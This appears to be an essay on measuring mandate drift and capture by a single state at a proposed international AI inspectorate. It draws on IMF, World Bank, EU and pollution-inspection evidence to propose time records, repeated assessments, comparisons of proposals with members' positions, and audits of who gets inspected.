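The IMF's climate work shows how staff can appear to drift when the record of what members have approved falls behind. In April 2022 the Fund's Executive Board approved a three-year budget that included money for this work. *The IMF's Climate Change Work* (Citrin and Rollins, 2026) found that departments spent $50.7 million in the first year against a budget of $34.1 million, an excess of almost 50% that had fallen to 13% by the third year. Someone looking only at the budget would have concluded that staff were doing far more than members had approved. But much of the extra work came from the trust for climate and health challenges, which the Board had also approved but the climate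 budget did not cover.

The mandate's wording would not have settled the matter. Citrin and Rollins report that nobody had made clear which climate issues were important enough to a country's economic stability to count as "macrocritical". The Fund's managing director read the 2024 evaluation as finding the wider scope consistent with the legal framework and with members' priorities (IMF, *Statement by the Managing Director*, 2024).

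Members also disagree about what they want. When the Board discussed a further evaluation in 2026, it broadly supported the climate work, but "a few Directors" asked whether that work had crowded out the Fund's main tasks, according to the Bretton Woods Project's *New Independent Evaluation Office report calls for stronger integration of climate* (2026). The United States, the largest shareholder, was increasingly hostile to climate action. So the climate work was authorised if judged by the Board's decisions, but far outside what was authorised if judged by the wishes of the United States. The baseline for an AI body should be what its members decided together, with dissenting views recorded beside it.

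No AI inspectorate exists on which to try this out, so what follows is a proposal. At the founding, members could record:

- each task, the clause that authorises it, the range of staff time they expect it to take, and any neighbouring tasks they considered and refused;
- each member's dated position on the main choices, such as how strict the thresholds should be and what the body should publish;
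- the test procedures, the standard of evidence, and which way inspectors should lean when they are in doubt;
- the rule for choosing whom to inspect.

Members would confirm or change the record every two years or so and keep the old versions. Comparing the body's practice with the current version would then measure drift, and comparing versions would show the changes members had authorised. Each entry should name whoever proposed it and state whether the members approved it or only took note of it, as the IAEA's Board did in 2014. Otherwise staff could start something new and, if nobody objected, write it into the next version.

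### Staff time and job advertisements

The share of staff time spent on tasks outside the mandate is probably the easiest signal to collect, and it can show whether the body's work is gradually widening. The IMF has a time-reporting and costing system, according to the IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *Applying the IMF's Mandate*. But Citrin and Rollins based their spending figures on departments' own estimates and had no detailed figures for the Finance Department.

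Job advertisements are easier to obtain, and Liu has shown that they can track an organisation's work, but they miss tasks that existing staff take on. In the first year of the IMF's climate budget, climate work in the five regional departments rose from the equivalent of about 41 full-time staff to about 64. Over the budget's three years, those departments hired only eight climate specialists under it. Advertisements for specialists would have missed most of the increase recorded in the estimates of staff time.

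A rise in outside work also proves little without a comparison group like Liu's. Suppose the share of time the AI inspectorate spends outside its mandate grows from 8% to 20% over three years, while the average at five other technical bodies grows from 10% to 19%. Nine of the inspectorate's twelve percentage points then look like part of a general trend, perhaps because every secretariat has taken on more cybersecurity work. The other three need a separate explanation.

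The reliability of this subtraction depends on the comparison group. If Liu is right that secretariats follow their lead state, bodies with the same lead state as the inspectorate would all shift in the same direction, and subtracting their average would hide that state's influence. The group should therefore include bodies with other lead states. A trend shared by all the bodies can still be unauthorised in each of them, so the report to members should also include the twelve-point figure.

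The measure does not show whether the work was good or honest, since an inspectorate could spend all its time on inspections and slant every one. It also does not show whether outside work harmed the main tasks, which even well-placed people disagree about. When evaluators asked IMF staff whether climate work had crowded out other subjects in the Fund's regular country reviews, 27% said it had to a great extent and 44% said it had slightly or not at all. A large majority of national authorities saw little or no crowding out.

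### Repeating a sample of assessments

A second team has to repeat some of the findings to test them. The World Bank has long done something similar. Each project team rates its own results, and the Bank's evaluators then review the rating on paper. They lower about a third of the ratings and raise only 2%, according to the World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *Selfies in Evaluation*. Carelessness is unlikely to explain such one-sided errors.

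The paper review misses a lot because reviewers see the team's report but rarely the evidence behind it. When evaluators studied projects in the field, they lowered another 23% of the reviewed ratings and raised 8%, although some projects may have changed in the meantime. At an AI inspectorate, rereading the file would probably not be enough, so a second team would have to rerun the tests.

The number of tests the second team must rerun depends on how common slanted findings are and how reliably the team recognises them. Suppose the inspectorate tests 50 models a year for 40 dangerous skills each, which gives 2,000 findings, and staff have slanted 5% of them. If the second team recognises every slanted finding it rechecks, rechecking 20 findings drawn at random gives it a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of catching at least one. For a 95% chance, it must recheck 59. If it recognises only 60% of the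 slanted findings it rechecks, 20 rechecks give it a 46% chance, and it needs 99 to reach 95%.

Honest testers also make mistakes, so a single wrong finding does not show drift. The direction of the errors is more informative. If the second team finds 20 errors and there is no bias, the chance that 15 or more favour the same side is about 4%.

However, if one finding in ten contains an error, the team needs about 200 rechecks to collect 20 errors. At 20 rechecks a year, that would take ten years, and most of the original inspectors would have left by then under a seven-year limit. The test can also miss real bias. Even if three-quarters of all errors favour one side, a batch of 20 will split 15 to 5 or more unevenly in that direction only about 62% of the time.

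An even split is also not always the right standard. If members told inspectors to treat doubtful results as dangerous, most errors should overstate the danger. Members therefore need to state in the founding record which way inspectors should lean.

Testers keep finding better ways to draw out what an AI model can do, so a second team that tests a model a year later will tend to record higher scores. Nearly every apparent error in the first team's results would then understate the danger, even if that team was unbiased. The second team therefore needs the same version of the model and the same tools as the first. It could also compare the corrections across developers. Better tools should raise all developers' scores by roughly similar amounts, so a much larger correction for one country's companies would be suspicious.

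Rechecks cannot reveal a bias that both teams share. If all the specialists come from the same few laboratories, they may make the same mistakes and confirm each other's results.

### Proposals and members' positions

Drift may also appear in the secretariat's proposals. Suppose positions are scored from 0 to 1, where 1 is the strictest standard, and over twelve questions the middle member's position averages 0.50 while the secretariat's proposals average 0.65. The gap of 0.15 corresponds roughly to the staff bias in the delegation models.

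Political scientists have long proposed comparing members' stated preferences with what the agent later does. Heldt and colleagues mention the idea but do not use it. The method suits the European Union because its member states take recorded positions on many proposals. Thomson and Dumont (2022), in *A comparison of two views on the European Commission*, examined whether the Commission's policies were closer to the positions of the responsible commissioner's home state than to those of other states. They found clear evidence of this, alongside a general preference for more integration. Their data covered 359 issues, and both the Commission and the commissioner's home state took a position on 316 of them.

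Applying this to an inspectorate is harder. Governments may state a tougher position than they hold so that they have something to concede. The staff also know more than the members, and may propose a stricter standard because they have seen worse test results, which might have persuaded the members too. A gap between the staff's position and the members' is stronger evidence of drift if it remains after the members have seen the staff's data.

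The signal also misses proposals that staff never make. Secretariats that slant their recommendations towards the lead state, as in the model by Malis and colleagues, do so partly by leaving proposals out. Records of drafts that managers withdrew would help, provided that staff had written their proposals down.

### Who is inspected and who is not

Inspecting some parties more often than others can be legitimate. Under Indonesia's PROPER system for industrial pollution, field inspectors visit companies with a good record less often, according to the World Bank's evaluators. American tax officials give every return a quick check for warning signs. Both methods are used to choose whom to check. The idea that they could also be used to detect bias in the inspectors is an inference, though a fairly simple one if the body has written down its selection rule.

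A rule might require inspectors to visit every high-risk site once a year and one in five of the others. If the lead state has ten high-risk sites and ten others, it should receive twelve visits a year. A second country with two high-risk sites and ten others should receive four. The threefold difference follows from the rule. If the lead state received only six visits, the staff would have to account for the missing six.

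The staff also decide which sites are high-risk. By placing six of the lead state's sites in the lower category, they could reduce its expected number of visits from twelve to about seven without breaking the rule. The second team should therefore reclassify a sample of sites, as far as possible without knowing where they are.

Members could also compare how often inspectors find violations in different states. If inspectors find them at 30% of the sites they visit in the lead state and at 10% elsewhere, they may be waiting for much stronger suspicion before they inspect the lead state's companies. But those companies may also break the rules more often. To tell which, members could require inspectors to visit some sites chosen at random. If inspectors found violations equally often everywhere on these random visits, the gap would have to come from how staff choose the other sites.

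With only five to ten large developers, a year's visits may be too few to show a pattern. The signal will also miss cases where inspectors choose the right sites but look in the wrong places once there.

### How often an alarm is right

A warning from any of these measures may be false, and how likely it is to be true depends on how common drift is. Nobody knows how common drift is in inspectorates. Suppose, for illustration, that drift is present in 10% of years, and that a test detects it in 60% of those years and gives a false alarm in 5% of the others. The 60% and 5% rates are close to what the test of 20 errors would achieve against a strong bias.

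In 1,000 such years, drift would be present in 100, and the test would detect it in 60 of those. It would also raise 45 false alarms in the other 900. An alarm would therefore be correct in 60 of 105 cases, or about 57%. A year without an alarm would lower the probability of drift from 10% to about 4.5%, which is only modest reassurance.

| Share of years with drift | Chance that an alarm is right | Chance of drift after a quiet year |
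|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20% | 1% |
| 10% | 57% | 4% |
| 50% | 92% | 30% |

Evidence that is wrong nearly half the time should not lead to a director-general's dismissal. A more sensible response is to recheck more findings, say 200 instead of 20, or to look at a second measure. If two independent measures with these error rates both signal drift, drift is present about 94% of the time.

Using more measures also produces more false alarms. With four independent measures, at least one will go off in about 19% of years without drift. In practice the measures will not be independent, because a sudden change in the members' own aims could set off several at once and keep setting them off until somebody updates the baseline.

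### Staff aims or one state's influence

Members cannot tell from an alarm whose aims the change served. They have to divide the evidence by country to distinguish drift from capture, which require opposite remedies.

If ten of 20 errors overstate the danger and ten understate it, the overall test finds no bias. Dividing the errors by the developer's home country could still reveal one. Suppose that nine of the ten errors about the lead state's models understate the danger, and nine of the ten about other countries' models overstate it. A split that extreme would arise by chance only about once in a thousand times. It would suggest that the inspectors favour the lead state, because staff who simply wanted strict rules would overstate the danger wherever a model came from.

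The same reasoning applies to proposals, but only on questions where the staff and the lead state are likely to want different things. If both favour strict standards, a strict proposal fits either explanation. Members should look at questions on which the lead state wants a looser rule than most other members do. Staff with their own agenda would still propose a strict rule, while staff under the lead state's influence would propose a looser one.

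Some bodies will show both patterns, as the European Commission did. Even a clear tilt towards one state does not show whether that state gave instructions, placed its own people in the key posts, or did nothing while the staff tried to please it. Researchers would need staffing records and interviews to find out which.

### How staff could adapt to the measures

Any measure that affects careers changes how people behave. Ratings and reviews left World Bank staff with a "compliance mindset" that weakened candour, according to *Evaluation Scope and Evidence Base* by the Bank's Independent Evaluation Group.

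Time records are easy to adjust. An official who wants to work on elections can log the hours as "model safety", much as IMF staff can call almost any subject macrocritical. Job advertisements would probably become less candid once governments used them for monitoring. Human resources officers told Liu that internal rules tie a person's work to the published description, which puts some limit on the distortion.

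If staff know which findings the second team will repeat, they can take special care over those, so someone outside the secretariat should draw the sample after the findings are final. Staff could also, more subtly, write findings so vague that no recheck can contradict them. Almost no second test could disprove that a result "is consistent with dangerous capability", so the rules should require a score, a margin of error and a statement of whether the model crossed the threshold.

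Staff can write moderate proposals while pressing for stronger ones in private. If they win governments over to their own view, as Haas expected, only dated records of earlier positions would show how the gap between staff and governments closed. Inspectors can also fill a quota with short visits to easy sites, which is a reason to count days and tests as well as visits.

Honest inspectors who know that somebody is counting the direction of their errors might also overreact, softening a correct but unpopular finding to keep the numbers even. The World Bank's evaluators proposed rewarding accurate self-reports and auditing only a sample, instead of reviewing every report. That seems a better model for an AI body than a target for the number of errors on each side, but the evaluators did not present it as something the Bank had tried.

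### Access that the treaty must grant

Outsiders could collect very little of this material without cooperation from the secretariat or the companies. Members would have to write access into the treaty, before the body had anything to hide.

| Signal | Available without special rights | Access the treaty must grant | What others have tried | What remains inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work outside the mandate | Job advertisements, published budgets | Time records and spending by task | Liu's comparison of organisations; the IMF's review of climate spending | That such a gap would reveal drift at an inspectorate |
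| Direction of errors | Nothing useful | The tested version of each model, the test records, and entry to company premises for a second team | The World Bank's reviews of project ratings | That a second team can repeat AI tests closely enough |
| Gap between proposals and positions | Public speeches and votes | Drafts, including withdrawn ones, and members' dated positions | Thomson and Dumont's study of the European Commission | That governments would state their positions honestly |
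| Pattern of inspections | Whatever the body publishes about its visits | The full list of sites, their risk ratings and the reasons for each choice | Selection by record or warning signs in Indonesia and the United States | That the pattern can expose biased inspectors |

Rechecks would be the hardest to obtain, because a company would have to keep each tested version of a model for several years and let in a second team. That team could work under the same security rules as the first and take away only its scores.

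The people who run the measurements should answer to the members' conference, not to the director-general, whose work they would be judging. Members need not see the confidential files. Reporting that 15 of 20 errors favoured one side discloses no trade secret, although there are so few developers that even a count by country could identify a particular company. The treaty would have to specify who may see that breakdown, because members cannot distinguish drift from capture without it.
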